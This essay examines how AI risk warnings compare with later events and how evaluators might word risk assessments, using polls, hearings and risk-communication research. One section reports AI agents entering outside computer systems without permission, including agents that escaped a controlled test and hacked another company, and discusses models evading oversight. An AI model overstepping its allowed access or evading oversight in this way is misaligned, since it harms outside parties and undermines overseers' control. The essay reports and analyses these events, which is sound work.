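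Readers of the August report initially had less outside help. Under its policy, Anthropic aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request such a review of this one, but Thezvi noted soon after publication that it had not done so. The report did include a review by Claude, which raised concerns about whether training had made the alignment tests less reliable. Those concerns may be well founded, but a review by the company's own model can't show outsiders that the company's judgement is independent.

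## AI warnings and reassurances compared with what followed

Readers who can't check a risk report can still compare it with what happens later. A warning is a hit if the harm it describes follows. Few of the best-known statements about AI risk are clear hits, false alarms or misses, partly because many of them are about what a model can do rather than what will happen.

| Date | Statement | Score so far |
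|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 model because people might misuse it | Close to a false alarm |
| May and July 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI take precautions because they can't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons | None of the three |
| April 2026 | Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability | Right about the ability, no score on the harm |
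| August 2026 | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra has reached its Critical level for cybersecurity | Borne out by OpenAI's own later judgement |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as very low | Not a miss as worded, but the argument for it is now weaker |

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, saying people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or messages impersonating someone else. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". No serious harm from GPT-2 has become known since.

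OpenAI's delay in releasing the full-sized GPT-2 probably doesn't explain why nothing happened. In August 2019 two computer science graduates published their own copy of the model, so anyone who wanted to misuse it could have started months before OpenAI released the original. GPT-2 is therefore the closest of the five cases to a false alarm.

OpenAI described what people might do with the model but never said that misuse was likely. It gave no probability and presented the staged release as an experiment. A nine-month delay does little harm, so under the cost-loss rule even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it.

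The misuse did occur with later models. In 2024 OpenAI began reporting covert propaganda campaigns that had used its tools. This doesn't show that the warning was right about the earlier model, because almost any warning will come true if it can be applied five years later to a far more powerful system. Similarly, an evaluator who tells a hospital that one appointments agent is unsafe deserves no credit if a different agent fails in 2031.

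### The biology precautions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice in this way.

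*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, released in February 2026, directly tested the worry that AI could help novices build a virus. Researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to build one. Some participants could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without.

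Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the 95% margin of error on the difference runs from about 9 points in favour of the internet alone to about 6 points in favour of AI. The trial might have missed even a near doubling of the success rate by the models. It also provides no direct evidence about the stronger models that came later.

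So the trial doesn't refute "cannot rule out", but it does count against the stronger claim that models of that period could readily turn novices into capable virologists. Legislators sometimes hear something closer to the stronger claim. For instance, the Illinois Senate witness who spoke of meaningful help with a biological weapon claimed more than either 2025 designation had.

### Claude Mythos Preview

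Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reported that a handful of cybersecurity companies got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Critics called the restriction marketing, since describing a model as "too dangerous to release" also advertises its power.

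The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then examined Mythos Preview. The model became the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger. They can't show why it publicised the danger, and an accurate warning may still be good advertising. No one can say whether a public release would have led to serious attacks, because Anthropic held it back as a precaution.

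### Astra

OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra was resolved the fastest. The company moved from "cannot rule out" on August 7, 2026, to "Critical" on September 1. In hindsight, taking precautions in August was sensible.

The forecast itself deserves less credit, because it would have been just as accurate if Astra had fallen short of Critical. If OpenAI had said in August that Astra was 70% likely to reach Critical, the September finding would have been some evidence of good judgement. OpenAI also made both statements about its own model, using its own threshold. The September announcement reported a dangerous capability rather than actual harm, so it confirmed that precautions were needed but didn't show what would have happened without them.

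### "Very low" risk and the intrusions of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered or interfered with outsiders' computer systems without permission. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and neither company knew at first (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Other agents interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

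Anthropic's "very low" ratings covered the risk of a catastrophe involving its own models, so the incidents do not show that the ratings were wrong. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and the intrusion at the other company involved OpenAI's models. Some of the incidents may not have involved misalignment as Anthropic defines it, since an agent can overstep because a test was badly configured.

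The intrusions still weaken the case for the ratings. That case relied on the models being unlikely to evade oversight unnoticed, and an intrusion that a developer discovers late is a reason to doubt this. A purchasing manager who had taken "very low" to mean that an agent would stay out of systems it had no permission to enter would count the rating as a miss, however the report defined it.

### Why AI warnings are hard to score

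Many AI warnings have no deadline. Senator Ted Cruz recalled in Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA* that when he asked Elon Musk how likely AI was to destroy humanity, Musk said 10% to 20%. That figure has no date attached, so no number of years without a catastrophe can contradict it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a time frame in September 2026. In a post quoted in Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

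Even Hubinger's estimate is nearly impossible to check, since a decade without catastrophe would be consistent with it. If extinction did occur, nobody would be left to record that the warning was correct. The available record of extinction warnings can therefore contain only false alarms and warnings still pending, however good the forecasters are.

Warnings about smaller disasters are easier to test. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios story from October, reports that many people in the industry expect a major event within six to 12 months. Executives anticipate a large cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, power or water. By October 2027 it should be clear whether anything like that has happened. But the insiders gave no probability and no minimum size, so if an attack closed one regional bank for six hours, believers and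 sceptics could both claim to be right. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company doesn't treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable, so it would be a mistake to score the insiders' forecast as a company prediction.

Precautions make warnings even harder to score, because judging a warning that somebody heeded requires a similar case in which nobody took the precaution. The graduates' copy of GPT-2 provided such a case. For Mythos Preview, the similar case would be an equally capable model that anyone could use freely, released before companies had time to repair the flaws that such models find.

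People also remember the cases that fit their view of AI companies, such as GPT-2 if they think the companies exaggerate or the intrusions if they think the companies are reckless. Five famous cases are a poor sample, and nobody can calculate a false alarm ratio like the one for tornadoes without a complete list of AI warnings and reassurances.

### The request for a number in New York

On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under oath. Council speaker Julie Menin said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

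Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". In her view, developers shouldn't train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", KSAT reported. Dwyer replied that what mattered was OpenAI's commitment to safety.

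Decision theory partly supports Dwyer. When the possible loss is human extinction, the cost-loss ratio of most precautions is far below 1%, so all three percentages lead to the same decision. But this defence works only when the risk is clearly too high. Menin still needed to know whether OpenAI thought the present risk was acceptable, and Dwyer didn't tell her. Dwyer could have done so by giving a rough upper limit for a named model over the next year, with the reasons for it.

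The percentage also matters to anyone choosing between safeguards. A measure that halves the risk removes 10 percentage points if the risk is 20%, but only half a point if the risk is 1%. A city council facing several dangers could reasonably pay 20 times as much for the measure in the first case.

Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic. But the council heard a rough probability from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee, had already published his personal estimate of more than 10%. If Hubinger is right, the industry is running a risk of the size Dwyer called unacceptable.

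Refusing to invent a number can be honest, but Gaertig and Simmons' experiments suggest that Dwyer lost more credibility by saying "I don't know" than she would have by giving a range. She then made it worse by suggesting that Menin had been wrong to ask.

Menin also asked why the public should agree with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Dwyer said some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. Altman's and Dwyer's positions are compatible if the "bad things" are much smaller than a catastrophe. But a listener who doesn't know which risks OpenAI considers unacceptable could easily think the company was contradicting itself.

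### How officials and lawmakers responded

Officials paid attention to the warning about Mythos Preview, but by mid-May there was still no new federal regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff classified briefings in April, and that a bipartisan group of 32 House members urged the White House to act on models of this kind. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that leaders across the government were "spooked" by the latest models, and attributed the delay to disagreement inside the administration and preparations for a summit with China.

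Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that in June the government asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that restricting access would undermine American competitiveness. The government's response doesn't fit a cry wolf effect, because officials had seen technical evidence of a particular danger and some were ready to impose precautions that the companies had not chosen.

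Reactions to warnings of extinction were more divided. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". He has also called talk of danger to humanity a "hoax".

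Soon after Coxon's resignation, Cruz called the risk catastrophic. Later that month, in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), he said that much of what he had heard from giant companies "appeared to be rent-seeking", meaning that they wanted rules that would keep competitors out. He may have changed his mind, or he may think that the danger is real but the companies' remedy is self-serving. A survey that measured only his trust in AI companies would not distinguish between these possibilities.

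By late October, politicians in both parties were tired of hearing from the executives. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quoted Senator John Curtis, a Republican, calling the industry out of touch with ordinary Americans. Senator Bernie Moreno, also a Republican, had complained to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, thought the companies weren't frightened enough to deserve control. He objected to Altman's remark about accepting bad things and said that nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe.

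Congress's inaction doesn't prove that it disbelieved the warnings, because it had been slow to regulate technology long before them. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told reporters in September.

### What the polls measure

Most of the public appears to believe that AI is dangerous. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing development would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad, and about 69% had followed the companies' own calls for a slowdown. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

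Estimates of how many people believe AI could cause human extinction depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction and 73% a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. "High risk" is vague in polls, as it is in risk reports. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be concerned without calling the risk high, or could call it high because 5% is a lot for extinction.

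These results are evidence against the idea that the public has stopped listening after too many false alarms. People seem to accept that the danger is serious but distrust the companies that describe it. But people can agree with a warning in a poll without giving anything up. Half of the respondents in the ABC poll also said AI was good for them personally. To measure compliance, a study would have to test whether they would give up a useful chatbot, or pay more for a safer one, because of what the companies had said.

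### Whether the warners have cried wolf

In October 2025, while still in the White House, Sacks made one of the clearest accusations when he said that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was pursuing "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, writes that Sacks believed events had already disproved the predictions that AI would destroy humanity and replace most workers.

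That verdict was premature for any prediction that had no date or whose date had not yet passed. Sacks had a stronger case if he meant that some people had expected faster change than had occurred by 2025. According to Albergotti, Clark replied that AI might later learn to improve itself and progress much faster. This is a coherent reason for patience, but it could justify waiting indefinitely unless Clark also said what he expected to see and by when.

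Accusations of fear-mongering are more about AI executives' motives than about the accuracy of their warnings. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called their talk of doom part fundraising, part self-justification and probably a little ego. The article also says the warnings could be honest. Albergotti concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

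Showing that the warnings are sincere doesn't address every criticism. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti cites, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical for building what it fears. Senator Rick Scott objected similarly, saying that people with families shouldn't build something that will kill their families. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that exist now, such as the military use of AI. Even sincere and accurate warnings could have that effect.

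### Where the distrust comes from

Lawmakers seldom mention failed warnings when they explain their distrust. In the remarks that Curi and Raw Story quoted, Curtis, Khanna, Moreno, Cruz, Scott and Senator Ted Budd all had other complaints. If a cry wolf effect were the main cause of the distrust, we might expect one of them to have mentioned GPT-2. This is only weak evidence, because reporters choose which remarks to print.

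Suspicion about motives is much more common. Budd asked whether the companies were creating demand for their future security products, and the Los Angeles Times article linked the warnings to the coming elections and the companies' planned share offerings. OpenAI responded to such doubts by pointing out that it had paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is more persuasive than a speech, but it can also protect a company from the consequences of another incident.

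The main complaint from lawmakers in Curi's article is that executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. A technology can bring both, but Anthropic's conduct over its proposed AI safety bill is harder to defend. The bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and its head of public affairs later withdrew support for parts of the bill. The bill also defined a catastrophic incident as one causing 50 or more deaths, which caused an outcry even though California and other states include deaths in their definitions. People who don't know why a law needs a threshold might think Anthropic considers 50 deaths tolerable.

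Anthropic's late disclosure angered the administration. Amodei met Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company informed officials on October 8 and published a blog post on the evening of Friday, October 9. One official told Curi that Anthropic was "hiding the ball". Anthropic says that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews. A company that investigates first will raise fewer false alarms, but officials who learn of an incident weeks later may conclude that the company was concealing something.

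These explanations can all be partly true, and the polls can't separate them. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. The intrusions and late disclosures of 2026 can't have caused that rise. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, but a 3-point change could easily be chance in samples of this size.

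Distrust of a technology can grow without any failed forecast, as it did with genetically modified food. The IPS article notes that the share of Americans who thought such food was safe fell to 27% by 2020, although 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. It argues that trust in a technology depends more on whether people think institutions manage it responsibly than on how much people understand it. If that holds for AI, the public could lose trust in a developer that had judged every risk correctly.

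An experiment could separate the four causes. Researchers would show every participant the same AI warning and independently vary whether the source's last warning had come true, whether it sold AI, whether it had recently made an optimistic statement, and whether it had reported an earlier incident after two days or two months. They would then measure trust, how much weight participants gave the warning, and a choice that cost participants money. If failed warnings were the main problem, the source's record should matter most, even when the source did not sell AI. If motives were the main problem, participants should discount an AI company's warning even when its record was good.

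If every comparison split the participants in half, about 800 people would give researchers a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for any one cause, the size of the cry wolf effect that Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found. Researchers could easily recruit 800 members of the public, but not 800 legislators. A senator who attacks an AI company may also be saying what voters want to hear, so researchers would need to compare his attacks with his votes.

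## How to word an AI risk assessment

The speaker of the New York City Council wanted AI companies to put a number on the worst case, but there is a serious argument that it would mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are guesses, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of them.

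A probability can be based on similar past cases, a tested theory or personal judgement. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid from physics and thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory predicts whether people would lose control of an AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Among the AI experts, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

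Track records can't show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

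The objection is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may find extinction forecasts helpful, and that governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects. They want governments to respond to extinction risk with policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on the essay replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but that is a principle about government power, not evidence about the risk.

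An official who isn't given a probability still has to decide. If she rejects a precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, she is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 1%. The objection to giving probabilities is a strong reason not to rest her decision on a single figure for extinction, but a much weaker reason to withhold a probability range for a narrower harm that evaluators can test for.

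### Estimating a harm step by step

Assessors can make an estimate less of a guess by describing how the harm would happen and estimating each step. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend combining such scenarios with structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting experts' estimates and checking their calibration. They point out that most published estimates cover only what a model can do. Risk also depends on who would attack, what they would target and what would stop them.

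Suppose a hospital plans to give its appointments agent access to patients' records. The numbers in this example are invented. The evaluator's experts put the chance that an outsider makes a determined attack within 12 months at 50% to 80%. They put the chance that such an attacker gets the agent to reveal other people's records at 20% to 25%. If the agent does reveal them, they put the chance that the attacker takes more than 1,000 patients' records before anyone stops the attack at 20% to 30%. Multiplying the low figures gives a 2% chance that all three happen, and multiplying the high figures gives 6%.

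Each of those figures still involves judgement, but the hospital's security manager can compare the first with her own logs, which she couldn't do if the evaluator had told her only "2% to 6%". The experts also have to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. An attacker skilled enough to fool the agent is probably better than average at avoiding notice, so an estimate based on average attackers would be too low. The result would also be too low if the experts overlooked another way to steal the records.

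The evaluator should then say how much she knows. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend giving a range of probabilities and separately rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Even careful work can produce only weak knowledge when data are scarce, so a weak rating isn't a criticism of the evaluator. They also suggest comparing the range with familiar chances. For instance, a range of 25% to 50% runs from the chance of getting two heads in a row to the chance of getting heads on a single coin toss. Their proposed format, an AI Risk Report Card, still needs testing with readers.

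### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show whether there is strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two additional measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

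He illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because you know of only two blank sides. Lohn gives the probability as 1/3, the proportion of stars on the sides you have seen, which assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If you instead assumed that each hidden side was equally likely to be starred or blank, the probability would be 5/12, or about 42%. The belief and the plausibility don't depend on either assumption.

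Lohn suggests asking each expert to divide 100% between evidence for an AI catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. He then calculates the probability by dividing the first share by the sum of the first two. In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have held the same belief.

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
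|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

If these divisions were right, the groups would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the groups about the divisions, so the figures show only what they could have thought. Lohn takes their stated reasons as a sign that their beliefs probably differed too.

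Belief and plausibility are enough to settle only some decisions. Suppose a star would cost you $100. Paying $10 to avoid that loss is worthwhile, because the belief exceeds 10%, but paying $80 isn't, because the plausibility is below 80%. At $30, the answer depends on what you assume about the hidden sides. For the concerned group, almost every cost-loss ratio lies between the belief and the plausibility, so an official would need a rule for acting under ignorance, which Lohn doesn't offer.

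Combining experts' judgements adds another difficulty. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, their combined belief is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if they represent evidence against catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. A legislator could also mistake "99.85% plausible" for "almost certain".

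His practical advice avoids most of these problems. He wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A board can ask both questions without using the mathematics, and an evaluator can answer them in words.

### Harms with a record and harms without one

Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. The same is becoming true of some misuse of deployed AI systems, because developers log requests, blocked attempts and confirmed cases. A lack of incidents can also help analysts estimate risk. If 200 similar hospitals each used an agent for a year without a serious leak, the annual chance of one at each hospital is probably below 1.5%. If the chance were that high, all 200 would avoid a serious leak only about 5% of the time.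 This assumes that the hospitals would have noticed a leak, that their risks were independent, and that the agent and its attackers haven't changed since.

The same reasoning is almost useless for an unprecedented catastrophe. Even if the annual chance were 50%, four years would pass without one about 6% of the time. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, and four years without a catastrophe is barely evidence against a lower one. We can't use the record to tell an annual chance of 1% from one in a million.

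If there are past data on a harm, an evaluator should give a range and show the data. Otherwise, she should start with the evidence for and against the risk and name the assumption that matters most. She can then list the estimates of several named experts, labelled as opinions, instead of averaging them into one figure. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, in the UK government's Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit, advises that it may be better to give no number if analysts can quantify little of the uncertainty. A calculated range looks complete even when it omits the largest risk, and a list of opinions avoids giving that impression.

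She can also forecast smaller events that might lead to the catastrophe, for example by estimating how many times AI agents will enter outside systems without permission in the next year. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker for these forecasts, because readers can check them against what happened and the forecaster can build a track record.

### Rules that other professions use

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to fix the meaning of verbal probability levels by tying each one to a numerical range. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out the American standard. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British one, called the Probability Yardstick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has its own scale.

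| | US intelligence | UK intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 55–80% | about 55–75% | 66–100% |
| "Unlikely" | 20–45% | about 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Lowest level | "Remote" or "almost no chance", 1–5% | "Remote chance", above 0 to about 5% | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |

An AI developer that used one of these scales would have to say which one, because the climate panel calls a 10% risk "unlikely" but neither group of intelligence analysts does. The intelligence scales are also too coarse for the worst AI harms. A British analyst could describe both a 0.01% risk and a 4% risk as a "remote chance", but a board with a cost-loss ratio of 1% should ignore the first and act on the second.

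All three bodies report likelihood separately from confidence, meaning how sound the basis for a judgement is. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the situation is changing. The climate panel considers how much evidence there is and how consistent that evidence is. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also tells them to name signs that would change a judgement, to explain changes from earlier reports, and not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

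These rules have had limited success. The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) reviewed the American experience using information up to April 2019. Sentences that combined likelihood with confidence had confused senior readers, and ODNI's 2015 rule against such sentences didn't end the confusion. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default. Likelihood and confidence are hard to keep separate, because the facts that make an event seem likely are often the same ones that make an analyst confident. In NIU's example, "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is followed by "We have low confidence in this judgment", which makes no sense.

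Some analysts may not use the scale at all. One practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that someone needs to check whether people follow rules about wording.

Readers have trouble with the scales too. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) cites research in which people interpreted the climate panel's terms less precisely than the panel intended. Even senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed when researchers asked them what "likely" meant for a cancer risk. The lowest probabilities they would accept differed by a factor of about 10,000. It is safest to put the number in the sentence every time, before the word.

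According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency added percentages to two of its main product lines in a trial that began in January 1976. NIU says the agency also used letters to show confidence in the sources and later ended the trial, although some reports still gave percentages or chances out of ten.

Financial auditors give one of four standard opinions on whether a company's accounts are fair, without estimating how likely the company is to fail. AI auditors could adapt these opinions to judge a developer's risk assessment.

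| Opinion | Meaning for a company's accounts | Possible meaning for an AI risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all important respects | The evidence supports the stated risk |
| Qualified | They are fair except for a named problem | The evidence supports it except for a named claim |
| Adverse | They are seriously and widely wrong | The evidence does not support it |
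| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to judge | The auditor could not see enough to judge |

For AI, the most useful feature is that the last two are kept separate. "We cannot rule out serious misuse" could mean that an evaluator found worrying signs or that the developer didn't let her look, and a customer should respond differently in each case. But the labels can mislead. "Qualified" sounds like praise to an outsider, and people can mistake an unqualified opinion for a promise that the company is healthy, so an AI auditor would need to print the meaning beside the label.

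### Writing for executives without technical training

Some developers now support their decisions with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that safety cases presented to executives use plain English and define "unacceptable risk" by giving the probability and the size of the loss in money or lives. It also proposes a one-page chart of the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the confidence in the conclusion.

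Confidence figures are easy to misread. Barrett and colleagues examined a small, seven-element part of a safety case and found that 95% confidence in that part required 99.3% confidence in each element. In another example, with invented figures of 60% to 90% for each element, confidence in the whole was only 17%. This means only that the argument fails to establish safety. The system might still be harmless, but an executive could take the figure to mean an 83% chance of disaster. "We could not confirm that the safeguards work against a skilled attacker" would be clearer than "17% confidence".

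They also describe a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluator gives her verdict and declares that she understands the system and the decision, has actively looked for doubts, and has identified what evidence could prove the claim wrong. An executive can learn from this how the evaluator reached her verdict, but still needs an estimate of the harm.

Barrett and colleagues recommend describing a risk as "a 10% chance of harm" instead of "a 90% chance of no harm", because the second wording can encourage people to take the risk. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit recommends giving both wordings. Giving both is better when the evaluator also openly recommends what to do.

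The toolkit also warns that caveats tend to disappear as a message moves up an organization, leaving only the central number. A range is therefore safer than a single figure with a caveat, because anyone who copies the range also copies some of the uncertainty. The toolkit advises starting with the two or three caveats that most affect the decision and saying why they matter. Barrett and colleagues want developers to test such messages on their intended readers in randomized trials, and the results would be a better guide than any of this advice.

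### Rewriting "we cannot rule out serious misuse"

An evaluator could write this sentence to the hospital that wants to give its appointments agent access to patients' records. The table replaces it step by step, and the second column, read from top to bottom, is the finished warning. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Wording | Support for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the event and period | "We assessed the chance that an outsider uses the agent to take more than 1,000 patients' records within 12 months, with today's safeguards." | Mostly reasoning |
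| Give a range | "We put it at 2% to 6%. At 94 to 98 of every 100 hospitals like yours, it would not happen." | Experiments |
| State the basis and its weakest point | "We tried 400 attacks and studied a year of logs from 30 hospitals. Our evidence is moderate. Its main weakness is that we had two weeks, and a criminal could take months." | One experiment, and professional practice |
| Advise an action and say when it pays | "For the next year, let the agent see appointment times only. This would cost you about $40,000 and prevent a loss of about $4 million, so it pays if the chance is above 1%." | Experiments for adding advice, reasoning for the ratio |
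| Say how often the warning should prove false | "If 100 hospitals ignored this warning, we would expect 94 to 98 false alarms." | Reasoning |
| Name what would change the judgement | "We would reconsider if specialists attacked the agent for three months and failed. If it leaks records at any other hospital, disconnect it at once." | Reasoning, and professional practice |

No field study directly supports any of these steps, because the research on storms and evacuations compared places that had more false alarms with places that had fewer, and did not compare different wordings.

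Naming the event and the period avoids the kind of confusion people have over what a 70% chance of rain refers to. Stating the safeguards also prevents confusion. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that forecasts of asteroid impact normally assume nobody diverts the asteroid, while forecasts of AI risk rarely make clear what precautions they assume. Without the phrase "with today's safeguards", the hospital couldn't tell whether the 2% to 6% already accounts for the restriction the evaluator recommends.

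The range has the best experimental support. Jenkins and colleagues found that ranges protected a forecaster's credibility after a miss, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people didn't think less of advisers who gave them. But Collins and Mandel found that words did better than numbers when a low-probability forecast proved right, so the evaluator may lose a little credibility in most years by giving the range. She should accept that loss, because the hospital can compare a range with its cost-loss ratio but can't compare "unlikely" with it. Giving counts of hospitals as well as percentages should also help. The Institute of Medicine describes a test in which 1 of 24 doctors correctly interpreted a screening result from percentages and 16 of 24 did so from counts. But people who are bad with numbers can find counts more alarming, which is another reason to include both.

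Padilla and colleagues' experiment supports stating the quality of the evidence, since people used that information alongside the forecast. The evaluator could add, "Our range already allows for this," so that the hospital doesn't count the same weakness in the evidence twice.

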